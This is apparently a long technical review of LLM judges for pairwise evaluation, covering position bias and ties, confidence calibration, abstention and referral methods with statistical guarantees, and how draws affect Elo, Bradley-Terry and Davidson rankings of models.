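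Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, applied this rule to search results. Four small open models had to choose which of two passages was more relevant to a query, with no tie option. Human assessors had graded one passage in every pair higher, so none of the resulting ties was correct. These are the results for queries from 2019:

| Model | Right in both orders | Flipped, so tied | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy of one call |
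|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 89.5% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 84.7% | 73.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 87.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |

The last column follows from the others. When a verdict flips, exactly one of the two calls is right, so half of the flips count as correct. By that measure the models are nearly equal. Qwen looks best when ties don't count, but it also flips most often. Anyone who reports accuracy without ties should therefore report the tie rate beside it. (On queries from 2020, tie rates were about 30–42%. The study gives 24% for Llama, but its other figures for that model imply 30%.)

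Many of the flips were not close calls. Nearly a third of comparisons between one of the best passages and an irrelevant one ended in a tie. On about 75% of all tied pairs, the model gave each of its two contradictory choices a probability above 0.95.

A simple model shows how position bias can be mistaken for equal quality. Suppose a judge adds a bonus b to the score of whichever answer comes first, then picks the answer with the higher total. Swapping the order flips its verdict whenever the quality gap is smaller than b, so treating a flip as a tie makes b the tie threshold. A strongly biased judge will therefore tie pairs with clear winners, and one with little bias will still pick winners between answers that are almost equal.

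A flip is still a useful sign that a verdict is unreliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, which has a reference winner for each pair. The judges flipped on 31–50% of pairs. Their verdicts from the first order matched the reference for 60–69% of the pairs that didn't flip but only 47–51% of those that did, which is about as good as a coin toss. A flip doesn't mean that the answers are equal, though, so "no stable verdict" would be a more accurate label than "tie", and closer to an abstention.

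Adding votes does not solve the problem if they share the same bias. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) used two prompts in both orders, for four votes per pair, and looked at the pairs that split 2–2. In 232 of 240 such ties, a Gemma judge had chosen the same position all four times.

### Combining a tie option with both orders

A tie option might be expected to prevent flips, since an undecided judge could choose it. Zarei, Chang and colleagues tested this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), using four judges and summaries of 200 news articles. Each judge saw the article either before or after the summaries, which made eight settings. Without a tie option, verdicts flipped on 24–53% of pairs, and in seven of the settings the judge favored the summary next to the article.

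The tie option made verdicts less consistent in six of the eight settings. In one, GPT-5-mini without the option flipped its choice on 27.1% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. With the option, it flipped on only 12.8%, but on another 26.4% it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called a tie, but in one setting offering the option still raised its flip rate from 53.2% to 69.8%.

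Zarei and colleagues got the most consistent verdicts by having judges assess four criteria separately and write an analysis of each summary before choosing a winner or a tie. This cut inconsistent verdicts by 44–65% compared with assessing the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. However, the judges called a tie in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9–29%. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether those ties were correct. Some of the summaries judged as tied may really differ, as with Claude and the citations.

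Still, a tie in both orders seems better evidence of equality than a flip. Zarei and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the summaries were, on a scale where 1 is identical. Pairs that flipped under forced choice were hardly more similar than consistent pairs (0.876 and 0.868). Pairs that three of the judges called ties in both orders averaged 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs on which they picked a winner each time. Both differences are small, and similar summaries can still differ in quality.

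### Adding up probabilities from both orders

The flip rule treats a narrow choice the same as a confident one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, instead use the probabilities that the judge gives to a win, a loss and a tie. They add each outcome's probabilities from the two orders and choose the outcome with the largest total. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities for answers X and Y:

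| | X is better | Y is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shown first | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Y shown first | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.20 |

The judge picks whichever answer comes first, so the flip rule records a tie. TrustJudge picks Y because the judge favored Y strongly in one order and X only slightly in the other.

Wang and colleagues compared this with the flip rule on sets of four answers. The share of sets with contradictory verdicts fell from 7.2% to 1.9% with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and from 11.7% to 2.8% with GPT-4o. The share of verdicts that exactly matched the reference rose from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o.

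Part of this improvement comes from having fewer ties. Wang and colleagues count it as a contradiction if A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. That pattern is natural when a tie means "too close to tell", and a method that breaks ties will produce it less often. They also score a tie as wrong whenever the reference has a winner, so even breaking ties at random would raise measured accuracy.

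Adding probabilities doesn't help much when a judge is nearly certain in both orders but favors a different answer in each. If it gives X 0.97 in one order and Y 0.96 in the other, X wins by a meaningless margin. Wang and colleagues therefore record a tie when the two largest totals differ by no more than a tolerance, δ, for which they recommend a small positive value. Like any tie threshold, δ should be tested on labeled pairs.

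The probabilities may also be badly calibrated. Landesberg compared two ways of getting them on 490 pairs. When he used the model's probabilities for the words "A" and "B", the most confident predictions for A averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of those comparisons. When he asked the judge to write down the probability that A was better, the most confident predictions for A averaged 0.88, and A won 76%. The average error was 0.27 for the first method and 0.12 for the second. The written probabilities were still unreliable in places, and A won only 46% of the comparisons in the group where they averaged 0.69.

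### How to test a judge prompt

A useful test of a judge prompt includes pairs known to be equal and pairs known to be unequal, because a prompt can do perfectly on one kind while failing on the other.

1. **Collect equal pairs.** Most should have the same content but different wording, length or formatting. Identical copies are too easy: Claude and DeepSeek tied every pair of identical answers that Zhao and colleagues showed them, but often picked a winner when one answer had citations.
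2. **Collect unequal pairs.** Several people should agree on the winner. Include moderate gaps as well as obvious ones, and make sure that the better answer is sometimes shorter and sometimes plainer. Keep borderline pairs separate, since they have no clearly correct verdict.
3. **Run every pair in both orders, and repeat one order.** The repeat helps to separate randomness from position bias. Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons and saw no verdict change, but *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two other judges sometimes changed their verdicts on an identical prompt, even with the randomness setting at zero.
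4. **Count each combination of verdicts separately,** as in the table below.
5. **Choose a prompt on half of the pairs and check it on the other half.** If a judge makes no mistakes on 100 pairs, its true error rate could still be about 3%.

| Verdicts in the two orders | If the answers are equal | If one answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Tie both times | Correct | Missed a real difference |
| Same answer wins both times | False preference | Correct if it is the better answer |
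| Same position wins both times | Position bias | Position bias |
| Tie once, winner once | Unstable | Unstable |

It is better to keep these results separate, because a single accuracy such as acc_eq would depend on how many equal pairs the developer happened to include. A developer creating preference data might reject any prompt that gives false preferences on more than 2% of equal pairs, then choose the remaining prompt that finds the most real differences. For best-of-n selection, the developer can simply choose the prompt that most often finds the better answer.

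## Deciding when a judge should abstain or refer the case

An unreliable judge does less harm if a developer can tell which of its verdicts to distrust. The judge can abstain on those comparisons, and the developer can leave them undecided or refer them to a stronger judge or a person.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong verdict carries a loss of 1, a referral carries a loss of c, and the reviewer is always right. The expected loss from accepting a verdict is the chance that it is wrong, so the developer should refer the case whenever that chance exceeds c. If c is 0.2 and the judge is 70% sure, accepting the verdict has an expected loss of 0.3, so the developer should refer the case. If the judge is 85% sure, the expected loss is only 0.15, so the developer should accept the verdict.

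Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss from a referral rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the same as the expected loss from accepting the verdict of a judge that is 70% sure.

The chance of error is easier to interpret when the judge gives a separate probability for a tie. If it gives A 10%, B 10% and a tie 80%, recording a tie has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it gives A 45%, B 45% and a tie 10%, any verdict is more likely wrong than right, and the case needs to be referred. A judge that had to choose between A and B would report 50% for each in both cases.

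### The error-coverage curve

An error-coverage curve shows what a developer gains by letting a judge abstain. For a confidence threshold λ,

coverage = P(confidence ≥ λ)

error = P(verdict is wrong, given confidence ≥ λ)

Lowering λ raises coverage and usually raises the error rate too. This made-up example has 1,000 comparisons and a well-calibrated judge. The last column is a total that counts each error as 1 and each referral as 0.2.

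| Lowest confidence accepted | Verdicts added | Wrong among those | Coverage | Error among all accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 20% | 5% | 170 |
| 85% | 300 | 45 | 50% | 11% | 155 |
| 70% | 300 | 90 | 80% | 18% | 185 |
| 55% | 200 | 90 | 100% | 23.5% | 235 |

The policy with the lowest total cost accepts verdicts at 85% and above. Accepting the 70% group as well would save 60 in referral costs but add 90 in error costs, even though the overall error rate would be 18%, still below c. A developer who limits only the average error among accepted verdicts can therefore accept many that the cost rule would refer.

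The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the verdicts. If a judge halved all its confidence figures, the curve would stay the same, but the figures would no longer be calibrated and the cost rule would fail. Researchers therefore measure calibration and ranking separately. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that good calibration does not guarantee good ranking. For example, a judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which verdicts to refer.

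### Where a confidence figure can come from

The simplest source is the judge's own statement of how sure it is. A developer can also read the probabilities that the model gives to the words "A" and "B", ask for the probability that A is better, or check whether the verdict survives a repeat or a change of order. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, compared several of these sources on pairs with a human winner. These are the results for the open model Qwen2.5-14B on Chatbot Arena data:

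| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.114 | 0.476 |
| Token probability, one order | 0.207 | 0.697 |
| Whether the verdicts agree in both orders | 0.177 | 0.680 |
| Average token probability over both orders | 0.169 | 0.744 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but was the worst at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be correct. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 for all four judges on all three main datasets, so a developer could not have used it to pick out the errors. Averaging the probabilities from both presentation orders gave the best ranking. As with TrustJudge, if a judge confidently contradicts itself when the order is swapped, the two verdicts nearly cancel out, which marks the pair as unreliable.

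Token probabilities have other weaknesses. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that they rose above 0.999 when a judge wrote its verdict in a structured format, leaving little difference by which to rank verdicts. On three Qwen3.5 models, wrong verdicts tended to have higher token probabilities than correct ones (AUROC 0.32–0.49). The paper's method instead uses signs of doubt in the judge's written checks, such as steps that don't support the verdict. This raised AUROC to 0.56–0.70 for those models and gave 0.66–0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini, without any extra model calls.

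Reasoning creates a further problem, because a judge that writes out an argument for A will then give "A" a high probability. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, avoid this by sampling several chains of reasoning and counting the verdicts. They then adjust the judge's probabilities to match human labels, including ties. Their method gives each pair a score z and learns two cutoffs, α₁ and α₂:

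P(A wins) = σ(α₁ − z)

P(tie) = σ(α₂ − z) − σ(α₁ − z)

P(B wins) = 1 − σ(α₂ − z)

With cutoffs of −1 and 1 and a z of 0, each answer has a 27% chance of winning, and the remaining 46% is the separate tie probability that the cost rule requires. However, every pair with the same z gets the same chance of a tie, so the method can't distinguish two equal answers from two that the judge can't compare.

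When token probabilities are unavailable, the judge can also be asked to state a probability, as in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. Agreement across repeated runs seems to be a poor measure of confidence, since a judge with a consistent bias will repeat the same mistake. Badshah and colleagues ran two judges five times per pair and used the share of matching verdicts as confidence. Accuracy rose by 7–10 percentage points, but in five of six tests the AUROC was no better than chance.

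Developers with access to a model's internal activity can also train a linear probe (a simple classifier) on it, as in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025).

### Disagreement among judges

A split between different judges is a good reason to refer a case, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

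n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five small open models with two prompts each made ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three together were worth only about 1.4.

Each of those three judges was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the judges' average of 71%.

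Adding weaker judges made the panel's errors more independent but did not necessarily improve its verdicts. On RewardBench, a panel of six frontier models and five open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority of the three frontier models alone. A developer who uses a panel should therefore have people check a sample of its unanimous verdicts too.

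### How well calibrated are recent models?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on the 350 difficult pairs in JudgeBench. The table shows the results for stated confidence:

| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1 points |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 points |
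| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 points |

GPT-4o was no better calibrated when its confidence came from other sources. Its calibration error was 47.1 points with ten repeated runs and 45.1 with token probabilities. Some of the smaller judges had accuracies far below 50%, which suggests that the scoring counted other outcomes as errors besides wrong choices. These gaps may therefore overstate how overconfident the judges were.

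Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). But answering questions is a different task from judging answers. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the probability that each of 320 answers was correct. Its Brier score was 0.232, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%.

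### Trust or Escalate, step by step

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, gives a way to choose a confidence threshold with a guarantee about the judge's agreement with people. A developer picks a target for agreement, such as 90%, and an acceptable chance of missing it, δ, such as 10%. The method has three parts.

In the simulated annotators method, the judge sees five comparisons with one person's verdicts and predicts which answer that person would choose in a new pair. It repeats this with examples from four other people. The method averages the five probabilities for each answer, picks the answer with the higher average and uses that average as its confidence. If the five probabilities for A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.74.

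When GPT-4-turbo judged summaries of Reddit posts, this method had a calibration error of 0.039, compared with 0.196 for token probabilities. AUROC rose only from 0.731 to 0.755. Examples with random verdicts already cut the calibration error to 0.079, so most of the improvement did not come from imitating real people.

Badshah and colleagues found simulated annotators worse than plain token probabilities at ranking verdicts, with an AUROC of 0.608 for Qwen2.5-14B on the Arena data. But they used the share of the five runs that agreed, which can only be 3, 4 or 5 out of 5, whereas Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities. The comparison may therefore understate how well the original method works.

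To set a confidence threshold for accepting a judge's verdicts, the developer needs a few hundred human-labelled pairs; Jung and colleagues mostly used 500. The developer starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the labels. The developer then calculates an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would produce so few errors with a probability of at least δ. The developer lowers the threshold until the bound exceeds the permitted error rate, then keeps the last threshold that passed.

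For example, with a 90% target and a δ of 10%, a judge that makes 5 errors in 100 accepted verdicts passes, because the upper bound on its error rate is about 9.1%. With 6 errors, the bound is just over 10% and the judge fails. Even a judge with no errors needs at least 22 accepted verdicts to pass.

In a cascade of judges, the cheapest judge evaluates each pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to the next judge. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. The developer sets each judge's threshold using only the labeled pairs that earlier judges passed on, and divides δ equally among the judges so that the guarantee covers the whole cascade.

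Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo, and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table compares the cascade with GPT-4 using a threshold based on the observed error rate, without the upper bound. Auto-J is a benchmark for judges.

| Data | Target agreement | Cascade: coverage | Cascade: runs on target | GPT-4: coverage | GPT-4: runs on target |
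|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

Without the upper bound, GPT-4 met the target only about half the time. At similar coverage, the cascade met it in just over 90% of runs, which satisfies the guarantee for a δ of 10%. Without abstention, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the Arena pairs and 63.2% of the Auto-J pairs. Jung and colleagues suggest that the Auto-J figure was low because that dataset includes ties.

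The savings depend on the agreement target and on how many annotators the judges simulate. At the 85% target, the cascade with one simulated annotator cost about two-thirds as much as a single GPT-4 call per pair. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much as that single call and raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%. At an 80% target, with one simulated annotator, it covered 77.6% of pairs for about a fifth of the cost of GPT-4.

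The system also tended to abstain where people disagreed. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each of 600 Arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of annotators chose the majority answer when the system gave a verdict, compared with 81.5% when it abstained. With so few annotators per pair, coin flips alone would give about 69–75%, so 81.5% is much closer to an even split than it looks.

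### Conformal thresholds and other selective judges

Conformal methods use labeled examples to set limits on error without assuming that the judge's probabilities are correct. *SCOPE* applies one to the judge's probability, averaged over both orders of the two responses. With a 10% error limit, each correct accepted verdict adds 0.1 to a total and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method picks the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the total at 1 or more.

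This permits 9 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, while *Trust or Escalate* would permit 5 for a single judge with a δ of 10%. The conformal method permits more errors because its guarantee is weaker. Its error rate stays within the limit on average over many possible sets of labeled examples, but a developer has only one set. In the main tests, the average error over 1,000 splits was 9.7–9.9%, so the error in many individual splits probably exceeded 10%.

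Coverage depended heavily on how hard the comparisons were. These figures are again for Qwen2.5-14B, with a 10% error limit:

| Data | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench | 76.6% | 50.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 68.2% | 20.0% |
| JudgeBench | 60.4% | 11.4% |

The smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave verdicts on only 2.3% of JudgeBench. A guarantee can keep a developer from relying on verdicts that are little better than guesses, but it can't make a weak judge useful on hard cases.

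Confidence that ranks verdicts poorly can also reduce coverage. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4's agreement with people did not always rise with its confidence, even with simulated annotators. The search in *Trust or Escalate* stops at its first failure, so a cluster of confident errors can make the judge abstain on many sound verdicts. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to give higher confidence to verdicts that people agreed with, and met their agreement targets more often.

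An unsure judge can look for more evidence before it abstains. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), judges checked factual answers, searched the web when they were unsure, and abstained if they were still unsure after reading the results. With a 20% error limit, Qwen3-14B accepted about 45% of its verdicts on trivia questions without a search. The guarantee that errors stay within the limit strictly applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method tries many pairs and picks the one with the highest coverage, so the study also reports a more cautious version that corrects for this selection.

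When there are more than two answers, a judge can narrow the choice even if it can't pick a winner. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first produces a shortlist that should contain the answer people prefer, then picks one only if it can certify the choice.

The best place to send a case depends on why the judge is unsure. A web search can settle whether a date is correct, and a stronger judge may find an error in a proof. Neither will settle whether people prefer a long or a short answer, so that case should go to several raters, and the developer should record the split in their votes as a soft label.

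### What the guarantees leave out

These guarantees depend on new comparisons being similar to the labeled ones. Jung and colleagues mildly violated this condition by setting thresholds on answers from some models and testing them on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in over 90% of runs, with somewhat lower coverage.

Applying a correction to a different task is riskier. Afrin and Shihab took corrections that made a judge's confidence more accurate on one task, such as math problems, and applied them to another, such as summaries. They ran 1,176 such transfers with 13 judges. In the main set of 448, a common correction called Platt scaling made the Brier score worse 34% of the time. Fitting it to 16 labels from the new task reduced that to 12%. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, made the score worse 13% of the time without the new labels and 9% with them. The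 difference in accuracy between two tasks poorly predicted whether a correction would transfer.

Sixteen labels can improve a judge's probabilities, but they are too few to support a 10% error limit with 90% confidence. That takes at least 22 labels, even if the judge makes no errors. Better probabilities can also lead to worse decisions when the threshold stays the same. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a correction pushed many scores below a fixed threshold of 0.5, which cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the overall decision loss.

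The guarantees also apply to accepted verdicts as a group, not to each kind of task. Suppose a judge accepts 800 comparisons of casual chat and is right on 95% of them, and accepts 200 comparisons of legal advice and is right on 70%. It meets a 90% target overall, although 30% of its accepted legal verdicts are wrong. A developer can set a separate threshold for each kind of task, but each threshold needs its own labeled pairs.

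*SCOPE* and the main tests of *Trust or Escalate* also don't account for ties. They measure only whether the judge picks the answer people preferred, and Badshah and colleagues removed tied pairs before setting the threshold. Suppose a judge accepts 500 pairs where people preferred one answer and is wrong on 50, which meets a 10% error limit. If it also picks a winner in 100 pairs that people would call ties, it disagrees with people on 150 of 600 verdicts, or 25%.

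Finally, agreement with a majority label means little when people are divided. Jung and colleagues count a verdict as correct if it matches the most common human choice, however narrow the majority. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B chose the same summary of a post about credit cards as the majority, but that majority was only 60% of the annotators. In another, the system abstained although 75% of annotators agreed. The Arena and Auto-J data have only one human label per pair, so agreement there means matching one person, whose choice might have been the minority one if more people had been asked. Where pairs have several labels, a developer should report agreement separately for clear majorities and close splits.

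### How dropping abstentions changes a win rate

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts. It prefers A on 400, prefers B on 200 and abstains on 400. A's win rate depends on what happens to the abstentions:

| Treatment of the 400 abstentions | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 400/600 = 66.7% |
| Count each as half a win | 600/1,000 = 60% |
| Refer them to people, who choose A 210 times and B 190 times | 610/1,000 = 61% |

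Dropping the abstentions assumes that A would win two-thirds of them, as it did among the other prompts. This is unlikely if the judge abstains mainly when the answers are close. Half credit assumes an even split, which is nearly right here. If people had chosen A in 280 of the abstentions and B in 120, A's overall win rate would be 68%, and dropping the abstentions would have given the better estimate.

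Without any referrals, A's win rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, even if all 600 of the judge's verdicts are correct. The developer could usually estimate A's overall win rate to within about 4 percentage points by referring a random 100 of the other 400 cases.

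## Ranking models when many comparisons are draws

A leaderboard combines thousands of comparisons into one score per model, so its designers have to decide how to handle draws (ties). They can drop draws, count each one as half a win for each model, or use a statistical model that gives draws their own probability.

How draws are counted can change which model ranks higher. Suppose A and B each face the same opponent 100 times. A wins 30, draws 60 and loses 10, while B wins 65 and loses 35. If draws are ignored, A's win rate is 75% and B's is 65%. If each draw counts as half a win, A's falls to 60% and B's stays at 65%.

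### What a draw does to an Elo rating

Elo, a rating system from chess, predicts each result from the gap between two ratings and then corrects the ratings:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

new R_A = R_A + K(S − E_A)

E_A is A's expected score. S is A's actual score, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. K controls how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose A has a rating of 1600, B has 1400 and K is 32. A's expected score is 0.76, so a draw lowers its rating by 32 × (0.76 − 0.5), or about 8.3 points, and raises B's by the same amount. A win would have raised A's rating by only 7.7 points, so A loses more from a draw than it gains from a win. That is reasonable if the draw is evidence that the models are closer in ability than their ratings suggest. It makes less sense if the models drew because the question was easy and both answered it correctly, as they might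 if asked for the capital of France.

Another common approach, according to *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), is to count a draw as a full win for each side. Tang and colleagues describe an online version of Bradley-Terry at Chatbot Arena that did this by applying a win and a loss at the same time. In the Elo example, A would lose 16.6 points this way, twice as many as when the draw counts as half a win for each side.

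Chatbot Arena used to publish Elo scores but switched to Bradley-Terry scores, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues considered better statistical estimates (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The switch did not settle how to treat draws, because the basic Bradley-Terry model allows only a win or a loss.

### Giving draws their own probability

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model adds a threshold to Bradley-Terry. A rater perceives a difference between two answers, equal to r_A − r_B plus a random error. If the perceived difference is more than α in A's favor, the rater picks A. If it is more than α in B's favor, the rater picks B. Anything smaller is a tie. With the logistic errors that Bradley-Terry assumes, this gives

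P(A wins) = σ(r_A − r_B − α)

P(B wins) = σ(r_B − r_A − α)

The formulas are easier to work with as strengths, λ = e^r, and θ = e^α:

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + θλ_B)

P(B wins) = λ_B / (λ_B + θλ_A)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

If A has a strength of 2, B has 1 and θ is 2, A wins with probability 2/4 = 0.50 and B with probability 1/5 = 0.20, which leaves 0.30 for a tie. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the model is plain Bradley-Terry.

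In this example A wins 2.5 times as often as B, although it is only twice as strong. Chen and colleagues point out that this breaks Luce's choice axiom, a principle from psychology under which the ratio of wins should equal the ratio of strengths. Davidson started from that axiom in 1970. He kept P(A wins) / P(B wins) equal to λ_A / λ_B and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

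P(tie) = ν √( P(A wins) × P(B wins) )

Since the three probabilities must add up to 1,

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_A λ_B))

P(B wins) = λ_B / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_A λ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(λ_A λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_A λ_B))

With strengths of 2 and 1 and ν = 1, the denominator is 2 + 1 + 1.41 = 4.41. A wins with probability 0.45, B with 0.23, and they tie with 0.32. (Chen and colleagues define ν so that it is half as large for the same tie rate.) The two models give similar results for close pairs but not for lopsided ones:

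| Strengths | Gap in Elo points | Rao-Kupper, θ = 2: win, tie, loss | Davidson, ν = 1: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2 and 1 | 120 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 |
| 3.16 and 1 | 200 | 0.61, 0.25, 0.14 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.17 |
| 10 and 1 | 400 | 0.83, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.71, 0.22, 0.07 |

Both models assume that ties are most common between equally strong competitors, but only Rao and Kupper's attributes them to the limits of a rater's perception. The standard forms of both use a single tie parameter for every pair and prompt, so the same two competitors are as likely to tie on a question about the boiling point of water as on a request for a poem.

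TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live, uses a threshold much like Rao and Kupper's. It assumes that a competitor's performance varies from game to game, following a bell curve centered on its true skill. If two performances differ by less than a "draw margin", the game is a draw. TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is, so a surprising result moves a new competitor's rating further than an established one's.

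These choices affect the size of a lead as well as the order. If A beats B 50 times, draws 30 times and loses 20 times, the estimated gap between them could be any of these:

| Treatment of the 30 draws | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|
| A full win for each side | 82 |
| Half a win for each side | 108 |
| Rao-Kupper | 120 |
| Davidson | 159 |
| Dropped | 159 |

Counting each draw as a full win for both models also turns 100 votes into 130, which makes the ratings look more certain than they are. With only two competitors, draws affect only ν, so Davidson's result matches the one without draws. With more competitors, draws also affect the strengths. If every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks competitors in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a draw, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection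 condition fails* (2014). Half-wins give the same order.

Some AI leaderboards use the Davidson model. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for hypothesis generation, uses it to rank models after an AI judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. The benchmark averages the two verdicts, so a judge that slightly prefers whichever answer comes first produces the same score as one that calls a tie twice. The benchmark separately marks which pairs received consistent verdicts.

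### Do draws mean that two models are equal?

Tang and colleagues tested whether draws help to rate models. They used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, each with 30–40% draws: 106,000 battles between 55 text models, 24,000 between 13 search systems and 30,000 between 17 models that can read images.

Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. They tested four rating systems: Elo, Bradley-Terry, TrueSkill and Glicko-2, a successor to Elo that tracks uncertainty. Where a system had no draw margin of its own, they predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected chances of winning differed by less than a chosen margin. They chose this margin on the first 5% of battles, using ratings that included draws, so that the choice would not favor ratings that left draws out.

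They then repeated the test without updating the ratings after a draw, though they still had to predict the draws. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the three datasets, and the actual accuracy on the image-reading models:

| Rating system | Change without draw updates | Change with random omissions | Accuracy with draw updates | Accuracy without them |
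|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% | 42.80% | 45.07% |
| Bradley-Terry | +1.1% | −0.1% | 46.96% | 47.46% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | 46.88% | 47.03% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% | 47.17% | 47.45% |

The changes are relative, so +1.1% is about half a percentage point. The control rules out that the ratings improved just because they changed less often. Ignoring draws even improved the prediction of draws at every margin Tang and colleagues tried.

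The improvement is real but small, amounting to five more correct predictions per 1,000 battles for Bradley-Terry on the image-reading models. Elo gained the most, but even without draws it was less accurate than the other three systems with them, so the choice of rating system mattered more than the treatment of draws. TrueSkill, the only one of the four with a built-in draw margin, gained the least, which suggests that part of the problem is how the other systems score draws. Tang and colleagues did not test the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model.

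Tang and colleagues explain this by arguing that draws depend more on the query than on the models. They found more draws on the easiest and most objective queries, and slightly fewer on the most subjective ones. At the other levels of difficulty and subjectivity, the draw rate did not differ significantly from average. These results depend on GPT-4.1's ratings of the queries, which they do not report checking against human ratings. A language model may also misjudge which questions are hard for other language models.

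Draws were about equally likely whatever the gap between two models' ratings, except in the 10% of battles with the widest gaps, where they were 4–11% less likely. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence that a draw does not indicate equal ability. However, Davidson's model also predicts only a weak effect. In the example with ν = 1, a draw is about 10% less likely at a gap of 200 points (30%) than between equal models (33%). Unless the gaps in these battles were much wider than 200 points, the result is hard to distinguish from that prediction.

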